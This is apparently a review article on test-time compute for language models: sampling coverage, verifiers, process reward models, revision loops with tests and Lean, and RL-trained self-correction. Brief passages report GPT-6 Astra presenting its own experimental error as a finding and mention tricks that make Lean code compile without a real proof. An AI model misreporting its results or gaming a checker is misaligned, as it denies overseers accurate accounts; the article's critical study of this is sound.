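Budget forcing works inside a single reasoning trace. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, s1-32B, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. When s1-32B tries to end its reasoning, the program suppresses the end marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three. The model corrected its own error, but the program controlled when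 it reconsidered.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) group inference-time methods by whether they use the extra computation to extend one line of reasoning, produce finished candidates, or choose among unfinished ones. They point out that a model with only one line of reasoning has to revise its own work to recover from an initial misconception, while a model with several may have another attempt that doesn't share it.

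### The chance that some attempt is right

Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a question has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent attempts contain at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The average of this probability over a set of questions is called coverage, or pass@k for k attempts.

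Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per question. If R of N samples are right, the chance that k samples drawn from them include a right one is

1 − (N − R choose k)/(N choose k)

which they averaged over the questions. Coverage often grew smoothly over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts.

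Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a stronger model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues. One attempt per issue cost $39 and solved 24.0% with GPT-4o, and cost $51 and solved 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's solve rate depends on having the grading tests available to pick the right attempt.

The 89% in the example applies to a question that the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt. It does not follow from an average accuracy of 20% over many questions. If the model succeeds 40% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half, its average accuracy is still 20%, but ten attempts per question produce a correct answer for only about 50% of the questions, because every attempt on the hard half fails.

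*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the measured solve rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems, so mixing the two models raised verified success by only 1.6 points in one comparison, rather than the 5 points expected if they failed independently. Even very different systems share failures. All 175 coding-agent systems that Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

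### Choosing among the attempts

A user needs one answer, so coverage is useful only if the program can tell which attempt is right. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt. Let τ be the share of right attempts it accepts and f the share of wrong ones. The program submits one accepted attempt at random, and fails if there are none. For a question with success probability p, an attempt is right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a right answer is then

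(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. Only the second depends on N. The table applies the formula to the example with p = 0.2 and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts.

| Wrong attempts accepted | Success with 10 attempts | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
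| 0% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong attempts cuts the 89% to 43%, and 90 more attempts do not help. A verifier that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often gives the same result as a single attempt.

Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 20% of the samples reach the right answer and 30% reach one particular wrong answer, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown and colleagues tested majority voting, selection with a reward model and a combination of the two on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The right answers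 that appeared only after thousands of samples were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model failed to pick them out.

Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K questions and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, even on questions the model rarely got right. The correct answers were therefore not all lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to identify.

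Passing a set of tests doesn't guarantee that a program is right, either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, then graded them with a much larger set of tests. Some weak models' accepted programs were right less often than a single program by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could make these models match it. They also penalized each accepted wrong program, since a hidden bug can do damage. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was then often below ten, and it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one.

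Iyengar's results can be consistent with this, even though strong models had higher false-positive rates on the same benchmark, because the two rates measure different things. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose every right program passes. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has Vicuna's rate of 1.5%, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and has GPT-4o's rate of 31%, then only 5% are wrong, because it writes so few wrong programs.

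Adding more verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers by a Llama model. On 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Replacing one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Success changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points.

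Iyengar assumed that each verdict takes as much compute as writing an answer, and compared ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between the two. Always using nine verdicts scored 1.7 points below the best division on MATH and 3.8 points below it on GPQA, because the compute would often have been better used to generate more answers. Using only one verdict was almost ideal on MATH but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. A strict verifier can also hurt performance when there are few candidates. With one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, filtering a coding agent's work with a language model reduced the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, since the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt.

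### Combining weak verifiers

Several unreliable verifiers can be combined into a good one if their errors differ and we can estimate which are more accurate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It bases these estimates mainly on how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, frequent agreement between them suggests that both are accurate. Weaver needs true answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often the model being checked is right.

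Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows the average accuracy of different methods for choosing one answer per question.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
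| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement over a majority vote. The self-verification method did slightly worse than taking the first answer, in line with other evidence that models are poor judges of their own work. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for the shortfall from perfect choice, unlike Song and colleagues.)

The verifiers used far more computation than voting, but voting over more answers would not have matched Weaver's accuracy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues plotted accuracy against total computation, including verification, voting levelled off early while Weaver kept improving. They also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores. On the hardest subset of GPQA, it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and added less than 1% to the computation needed to generate the answers.

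It is less clear how well this carries over to other questions. Iyengar applied Weaver's published scores to answers by a slightly older Llama model. Selection by these scores reached 86% to 93% on MATH, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On a larger set of GPQA questions, it reached only about 43%, below both the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict and the 72.1% Weaver scored on its own GPQA set. The two Weaver results don't directly conflict, because the model, the questions and the number of answers all differed, but a combination of verifiers evidently needs to be checked on each new kind of question. Weaver's assumption of independent errors may be part of the problem, since Iyengar found that judges often accept the same wrong answers.

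### Scoring steps instead of answers

A search can drop a bad solution early only if it can score unfinished solutions. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Early PRMs were trained on steps that people had labelled right or wrong. Snell and colleagues tried a PRM trained on such labels, but even best-of-N easily found wrong solutions that scored well. This was probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while theirs came from PaLM 2.

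They therefore generated labels without human annotators. The model generated several continuations from each step of a sampled solution, and the share that reached the right answer became that step's label. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. A PRM trained on these labels predicts how likely the model is to succeed from a given step. This differs slightly from whether the step is correct, because the model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one.

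Any such score contains errors, so a search for high scores also finds solutions that are scored too high. Snell and colleagues compared methods on MATH at equal generation budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N at small budgets but often worse at large ones. Lookahead search, which should have had the most accurate scores, generally did worst at the same budget. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps.

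The effect of search depended on a question's difficulty, which Snell and colleagues defined by how often their model solved it. On the easiest two-fifths of the questions, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two-fifths, where the model seldom found a correct solution without guidance, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest fifth, no method helped much.

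*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found the same reversal with other models and two kinds of verifier. When each method produced one finished solution per GSM8K question, beam search with a PRM scored more than 20 points higher than plain sampling. With 32 solutions per question, it scored about 5 points lower on GSM8K and almost 30 points lower on MATH. The comparison favoured beam search, because it generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it finished.

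To find out why, Yu and colleagues looked at failed searches that used the second kind of verifier, trained to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several continuations reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had found valid partial solutions and then dropped all of them. Some of these may already have contained errors, since one lucky continuation was enough to count as valid, but most of the failed searches had apparently been on a workable path at some point.

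Yu and colleagues found the greatest losses on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped on fairly hard ones. A likely reason is that Yu's team measured coverage and Snell's measured the accuracy of the chosen answer. Beam search concentrates on a few promising openings, so its solutions vary less and are less likely to include a right one. But a user with an imperfect selector can't make full use of greater variety, so a smaller pool with a higher share of right answers may give a better final choice.

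### Revising or sampling again

Snell and colleagues also compared new attempts with revisions, using the same number of answers for each. They sampled 64 answers per question and built training examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. To teach the model to edit instead of starting over, they preferred wrong answers with text similar to the right one.

The trained model's average accuracy rose gradually along a chain of revisions, even beyond the four it had trained on. But the model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, because the earlier answers in its training examples were always wrong. At that rate, a model that is right 20% of the time has to correct more than 9.5% of its wrong answers for a revision to improve its accuracy. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose from the whole chain, so that a right answer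 could still be selected if a later revision made it wrong.

With this safeguard, revising narrowly beat independent sampling by the same model. On a budget of 128 answers, easy questions did best with one long chain of revisions, and hard ones with several separate chains. Snell and colleagues reason that a first answer to an easy question is often nearly right and needs only local changes, whereas a hard question may need a different approach. Dividing the budget according to difficulty gave their fourfold gain in efficiency over best-of-N.

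This is fairly good evidence that earlier attempts can help a model trained to use them. But the advantage was small, and the comparison counted answers but not the compute used to reread earlier ones. The experiment dates from 2024 and used one model on one test.

Muennighoff and colleagues reported stronger results for sequential reasoning, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They concluded that longer reasoning scales better than parallel sampling because majority voting didn't match s1-32B. However, the votes came from the original Qwen model, which hadn't been fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%, and budget forcing then raised it to 56.7%. The test has 30 problems, so budget forcing added two correct answers. It added 0.4 percentage points on a set of 500 MATH problems and 3 percentage points on 198 GPQA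 questions. Accuracy levelled off after the program had stopped the model from ending its reasoning about six times, and doing this too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison and reached the opposite result. At equal numbers of output tokens, generating many short answers and using a trained verifier did better than s1 with budget forcing on MATH and the AIME. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models on chains of wrong answers ending in a right one, much as Snell and colleagues had done, and let the models revise until the budget ran out. Best-of-N with a verifier again did better, and Setlur and colleagues estimated that it used test-time compute eight times more efficiently.

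They also prove that, under certain conditions, this advantage grows with the square root of the token budget when the training data grows along with it. The base model's solutions to a problem must vary widely in how quickly they reach the right answer, and the model must have a reasonable chance of writing a better solution than its average one. Imitation then works poorly because there are too many different solutions to copy. When solutions varied little, fine-tuning did better than best-of-N.

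These results are stronger evidence that a verifier helps than that revision is weak. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, a verifier or a vote chose among the revisions, while the revising models in Setlur and colleagues' experiment had neither. Setlur and colleagues also count reinforcement learning as a verification-based method because it uses rewards in training, so their proof does not imply that models trained that way to revise are at a disadvantage.

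Broader comparisons have not found one best method. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning questions, generating more than 30 billion tokens, and found that the best strategy depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that it also depends on the process reward model (PRM). With a well-chosen strategy, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH problems.

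### Revising when the model is uncertain

A search can also combine early rejection with correction. *Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) describes a method that checks a solution in small units, such as sentences, as the model writes it. If the next-token probabilities suggest high uncertainty in a unit, a verifier accepts or rejects it. The uncertainty threshold sends roughly the most uncertain quarter of units to the verifier.

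After a rejection, the model receives the verifier's comments and rewrites the unit. A model that simply tries again often repeats its mistake, so the program also makes the tokens of the rejected version less likely, especially those the model generated with low confidence. If the verifier rejects the second version, the program returns to an earlier checkpoint, since the error may have occurred earlier.

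In the main experiments, the same Qwen3 model both wrote and verified, so the self-correction was intrinsic. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter version, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Single answer | Self-Refine | Once-More |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| LiveBench reasoning | 44.0% | 46.5% | 52.5% |
| GPQA | 48.0% | 49.2% | 55.6% |

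Checking after every one to four sentences gave similar results, but checking only every 128 sentences removed most of the gain. This supports the idea that it is better to catch errors before the model builds on them. A stronger verifier also helped on the 2024 AIME, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% when it verified its own work and 33.3% when the 14-billion-parameter model verified it, though the second result depends on outside feedback.

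Gao and colleagues did not compare Once-More with a majority vote or best-of-N. On the AIME problems, Once-More used 17% to 21% fewer tokens than Self-Refine, but Self-Refine ran for three rounds, which takes up to seven calls to the model. A vote over several answers might have matched Once-More's gains with similar compute.

It is also unclear what triggers the checks. Gao and colleagues say that their measure of uncertainty is near 1 when one token dominates and rises as probability spreads over several. But the formula they print falls as probability spreads, from about 40 when the likeliest token has a probability of 96% and the next four have 1% each, to 5 when all five have 20%. The program they ran may use a different formula. They report that wrong answers scored higher on their measure than right ones, and acknowledge that the check can miss errors the model makes confidently.

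### When backtracking counts as self-correction

Many search methods abandon a faulty line of reasoning and end with a right answer, much as a person does when correcting a mistake. Whether this counts as self-correction depends on what produced the new line of reasoning.

It seems best to count a system as self-correcting only if it meets two conditions: it rejects a passage because it judges the passage to be wrong, and it uses that failure in producing the replacement. Beam search meets neither condition, since it drops a partial solution because others scored higher, and the dropped solution has no effect on the others. A tree search that returns to an earlier point and samples again with no record of what went wrong meets only the first, so it is retrying. Once-More meets both, because the comments and the lowered probabilities carry information from the rejected version into the new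 one. The "raspberry" trace, in which the model rechecked its own count, also meets both.

A broader definition is also reasonable. A user who gets the right answer has no reason to care whether the model or a program around it did the backtracking. A reasoning model that writes "Wait" and tries another approach may be doing much the same search within its own text, so the narrower definition could give similar processes different names. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the whole system, including the program that controls the search. The broader usage also has precedent, since Tyen and colleagues called it correction when PaLM 2 replaced a deleted step it could no longer see.

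But if replacing a step without looking at it counts as correction, then so does replacing a whole solution, and best-of-N becomes a form of self-correction. Under that definition, we couldn't ask whether a model learns anything from its failed attempts, which is the main reason to study revision separately from sampling.

An experiment can test whether a model uses its mistakes or only benefits from another try. After a rejection, the program returns the model to the same point, once with information about the failed attempt and once without it. If the information makes success more likely, the model is using its mistake. Snell and colleagues made a similar comparison between revisions and independent answers from the same model, and found that revisions had a small benefit. Gao and colleagues tested the comments and the lowered probabilities by removing one at a time. Accuracy on the 2024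 AIME fell from 36.7% to 30.3% without the comments and to 33.3% without the lowered probabilities. They did not remove both together, so some of the gain over a single answer may come from having another try.

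## Revision guided by tests, proof checkers and tools

When a program fails a test or a proof checker rejects a proof, the model receives information it did not produce. A system can use this information to choose which answers to revise and to show the model what to change. If it only chooses which answers to revise, it is sampling again with a good selector, so experiments on outside feedback have to measure how much the model also benefits from being shown what to change.

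### How a check result enters the next attempt

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest gap between neighbouring numbers in a list. Its program subtracts each number from the next and returns the largest result, which ignores gaps where the numbers fall. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. For the list 3, 9, 2 the right answer is 7, but this program returns 6. A typical revision loop then works like this:

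1. A controlling program copies the code out of the model's response and runs the tests.
2. If every test passes, the loop stops and returns the code.
3. If one fails, the controlling program writes a new prompt containing the task, the failed code and a message such as "input [3, 9, 2]: expected 7, got 6".
4. The model writes a new version, and the loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

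The model's weights stay the same, so the message affects the next attempt only through the context. This message gives a symptom, and the model still has to work out that it ignored falling numbers. If the message were only "wrong", the model would also have to find an input on which its program fails. A compiler error usually gives the line where the compiler detected a problem, although the mistake may be elsewhere.

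*CRITIC* (2023) extended the loop to outside tools in general. The model drafts an answer, then critiques it using a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. If the model judges the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise, the model revises the answer. The method relies on examples in the prompt and needs no special training. Because the model has to interpret the tool's output, it can misread the output and stop too early or make a bad revision.

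The most detailed feedback comes from proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop built around Lean. A model writes a complete proof, and if the proof does not compile, the compiler's errors go into the next prompt. The model may also leave a placeholder where it has not finished. The loop then returns the "goal state" at that point, which lists what the proof may assume and what it still has to show. For example, in a proof that n(n + 1) is always even, the model might finish the case where n is even and leave a placeholder for the other case. The goal state would give "n is odd" as an assumption and "n(n + 1) is even" as the remaining goal.

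### What a passing check guarantees

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Arithmetic is a sound check of whether an expression equals 24. A test suite is usually a partial check, because it covers only a few of the possible inputs. If all the tests in the example used rising lists, such as 1, 4, 6, the faulty program would pass every one.

The two kinds of checker error limit revision in different ways. Suppose a system revises only the answers that its checker rejects, and the checker accepts a share τ of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Revision can then spoil only right answers that the checker rejects, and repair only wrong answers that it rejects, so in any round

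γ ≤ 1 − τ and c ≤ 1 − f

If the tests are correct, they accept every right program, so τ = 1 and revision doesn't break any of them. But wrong programs that pass the tests stay wrong. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the tests in HumanEval. At that rate, a model that started at 85% accuracy could not get above about 95%, however many rounds of repair it had.

Lean comes much closer to soundness than a test suite, but it certifies only the formal statement it is given. Requena and colleagues point out that this statement may not express what its author meant. In their loop, a reviewing model therefore checks every proof that compiles, both to confirm that the theorem has not changed and to look for tricks that make code compile without proving anything.

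Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that Lean marked as correct. By Lean's logical definition, cutting a piece out of a string at an enormously high position gave an empty string, but the compiled version of the same function returned the whole original string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, and the false proof passed only because it also trusted compiled code. Lean shows that extra assumption when a user asks which axioms a proof uses. Its developers fixed the mismatch within five days, but a loop that retries until something passes needs to check the axioms as well as the verdict.

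### Whether detailed feedback beats trying again

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, studied the verdict on an answer separately from the critique of it. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning, where a short program can check any solution. In graph colouring, the model assigns a limited number of colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In the planning problems, it lists the actions that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. All three kinds of problem have many possible answers, so ruling out a few does not reveal the solution, as it can on a multiple-choice test.

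In the full version, each new prompt contained every earlier attempt and its feedback, for up to 15 rounds. Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4 as the checker and gradually removed the feedback.

| Checker | What GPT-4 received after a rejection | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | Its own critique | Worse in almost all the domains |
| Sound program | A detailed, correct critique | Large gains |
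| Sound program | Only that the answer was wrong | Often about the same gains |
| Sound program | The original question again, with no history | Most or all of the gains remained |

GPT-4 did badly as its own checker because it rejected many valid solutions (its τ was too low), and the loop then replaced them.

The last row matters most because it shows that a score can rise greatly in a loop with feedback even if the model makes no use of the feedback. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 79% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁵), and a sound checker will always identify that success. For GPT-4 on these problems, most of the apparent correction came from selecting a correct answer among several attempts. Resampling also used fewer prompt tokens, since its prompts did not grow with each failure.

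The choice of problems may explain part of this. A player who learns that an expression equals 22 can rule it out, but gets little help in finding one that equals 24. This explanation is less convincing for planning, where a checker can identify an action that is impossible at that point in the plan. GPT-4 may have been poor at using good criticism.

Results for code repair were more mixed. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 debug their own programs on problems from HumanEval and APPS, another programming benchmark. Repair uses computation that could instead generate new programs. Once the researchers accounted for that computation, the gains from repair were often modest, varied widely between subsets of the problems and sometimes disappeared.

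The quality of the criticism did matter here. Repair gained substantially more when a stronger model explained the faults, and in a small study GPT-4 also did much better with explanations from people. Olausson and colleagues suggest that repair is limited by the model's ability to explain what is wrong with its own code. The results fit that explanation, but a stronger model or a skilled programmer may also put part of the solution into the explanation, so it is hard to separate the effect of better diagnosis from that of outside help with the answer in this design.

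These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Requena and colleagues tested newer models on formal proofs and found a clear advantage for revision. They used 100 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean. With 20 independent attempts per problem, every model they tested solved only about 5% of the problems, and more attempts hardly helped. They then let Claude Opus 4.5 see its previous attempt and the compiler's feedback. At the same number of attempted proofs, this improved the results more than anything else they added to the system.

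Memory came next, since the model tended to repeat older mistakes when it could see only its latest attempt. A history of five attempts helped, but short notes that the model wrote for itself after each failure worked better. With them, it proved 7% more theorems on average at a 20% lower total cost. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a context full of errors leads to more errors. Searching Lean's library of known mathematics brought a smaller improvement.

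With a larger reasoning budget and up to 50 rounds, the finished system solved 54.7% of PutnamBench. It also solved 59% of LeanCat, a set of problems in category theory. In an earlier evaluation, the same model without the loop had solved 12% of LeanCat in four attempts. The average cost across all the benchmarks was $12.60 per problem.

Some models used the feedback better than others. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models in the same loop. Bad imports, often from outdated versions of the library, caused 56% of the errors by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models. A model may spend many rounds failing to fix a missing import even when the compiler reports it exactly.

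One possible reason that revision beats resampling here, when it did not in Stechly's puzzles, is that feedback can locate a fault and let the model keep the sound parts of its answer. A wrong expression in the Game of 24 has few parts worth keeping. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.7, independently. A fresh proof is then entirely right only 2.8% of the time, and four fresh attempts produce a correct one 11% of the time. If the checker instead identifies every faulty step and the model rewrites only those, then after the first attempt and three revisions each step is right with probability 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, and all ten are right 92% of the time. This example simplifies real proofs, in which steps depend on one another and a whole approach can fail.

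The ablation by Requena and colleagues does not establish this explanation. They added the previous proof and the feedback together and, unlike Stechly and colleagues, did not compare detailed error feedback with a bare "wrong". Some of the gain also comes from finishing incomplete proofs, which is closer to working in stages than to correcting an error.

### When extra material does damage

Outside information helps only if it is reliable or the model can recognize when to ignore it. Neither condition held in Reitich's programming experiment, where Llama 3.2 broke 100 of its 357 passing programs when given helper material from Mistral, compared with 28 without it.

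Llama broke 83 programs only when the helper material was present and 11 only when it was absent. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share of programs broken is 15 to 25 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. The programs, instructions and tests were the same in both conditions, so the helper material caused the difference.

Another 603 programs had failed their tests at the start. To break even, a system that revised all 960 programs would have to repair 28 of those 603 without the helper material, or 100 (about 17%) with it. Reitich did not test whether Mistral's material makes that many repairs possible.

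A system that ran the tests before revising would have avoided all of these losses, since it would have left the 357 passing programs alone. Llama instead saw helper material from another model beside its own program, with nothing to show which was right, and often ended up with a program that no longer worked. Feedback from a check and advice from another model both count as outside feedback, but in practice they differ in whether they show that a program already works.

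### Long projects with and without a proof checker

The largest projects using this kind of loop are now formal proofs. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and about 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic, it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the compiled-code trick, and a separate program confirmed that the agents proved the intended statement.

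*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. Each agent could compile its work in Lean as often as it liked before submitting it to a shared repository, where a grader checked it again. No researcher directed the work, but Anthropic gave the agents 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

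A checker can also find faults that human experts missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments, such as missing assumptions, and 34 more notable departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the final proof uses a different argument to avoid the problem.

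Agents do less well on work that no program can check in full. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the next round, and that they tended to rely on their first attempts on research tasks.

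In the first round, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The evidence of the error was in its results, but nothing marked it as an error, whereas a comparable mistake in Lean would have stopped the proof from compiling.

These projects illustrate what a proof checker makes possible, but they differ from Epoch's tasks in too many other ways to credit the checker with the whole difference in results. The mathematicians' proofs already existed, and in every case people supplied a plan, intermediate goals or continuing direction. The proof projects also used teams of agents and, for Fermat's Last Theorem, billions of tokens. Epoch's tasks were vaguer, and a model may fail at them because it misjudges what a good result looks like. Developers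 also train models on problems that a program can grade, which could make the models better at such work even without a checker.

Selection bias is another problem, since companies have more reason to announce a finished proof than an abandoned one. Martin does mention that early attempts in the first project on Fermat's Last Theorem broke down because agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof solved the problem. Lean could check the proofs both before and after the move, so the checker alone was not enough.

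To test this directly, researchers could give agents running the same model the same theorems and budget, show Lean's messages to only half of them, and grade them all with Lean at the end. They could run the reverse test on Epoch's tasks by adding a few automatic checks, such as a warning when many runs return no answer, and seeing whether models then went back and repaired their experiments.

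## Reinforcement learning that trains a model to revise

Tests and proof checkers can show a model errors it would have missed, but many tasks have no such check. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to revise well on their own, using the true answers only to compute rewards during training. The best-known method is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

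### Training on examples of repairs

Kumar and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt MATH problems twice, telling it before the second attempt that there might be an error and that it should correct the error "if any". They built two training sets from its answers. One followed the STaR method and kept only the pairs of attempts in which the model corrected a wrong answer. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right answers the model had given separately to the same problem. They also made a version of each set that included some pairs of two right answers, to teach the model to leave right answers alone.

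The table gives the results on 500 test problems. Repaired and spoiled answers are shares of all the problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

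Every first attempt in the plain STaR set was wrong, as in Snell and colleagues' training data, and the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding pairs of right answers prevented most of these errors but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With the same kind of pairs added, the Pair-SFT model never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for when a model improves its first attempt and then changes it little or not at all.

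They also found a distribution shift, meaning that the errors in the training data differed from the errors the model made later. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but worse at correcting its own. They found a similar gap in programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the model's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

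On-policy training avoids this mismatch because the current version of the model writes the attempts it learns from. *Recursive Introspection* (2024) describes an earlier on-policy method, RISE, which repeatedly collected several rounds of attempts from the current model and trained it on them using a reward function. The trained models improved over successive attempts. However, according to Kumar and colleagues, RISE relied largely on a stronger teacher, and its preliminary results without one showed only minor gains over five attempts.

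### Why rewarding the second attempt is not enough

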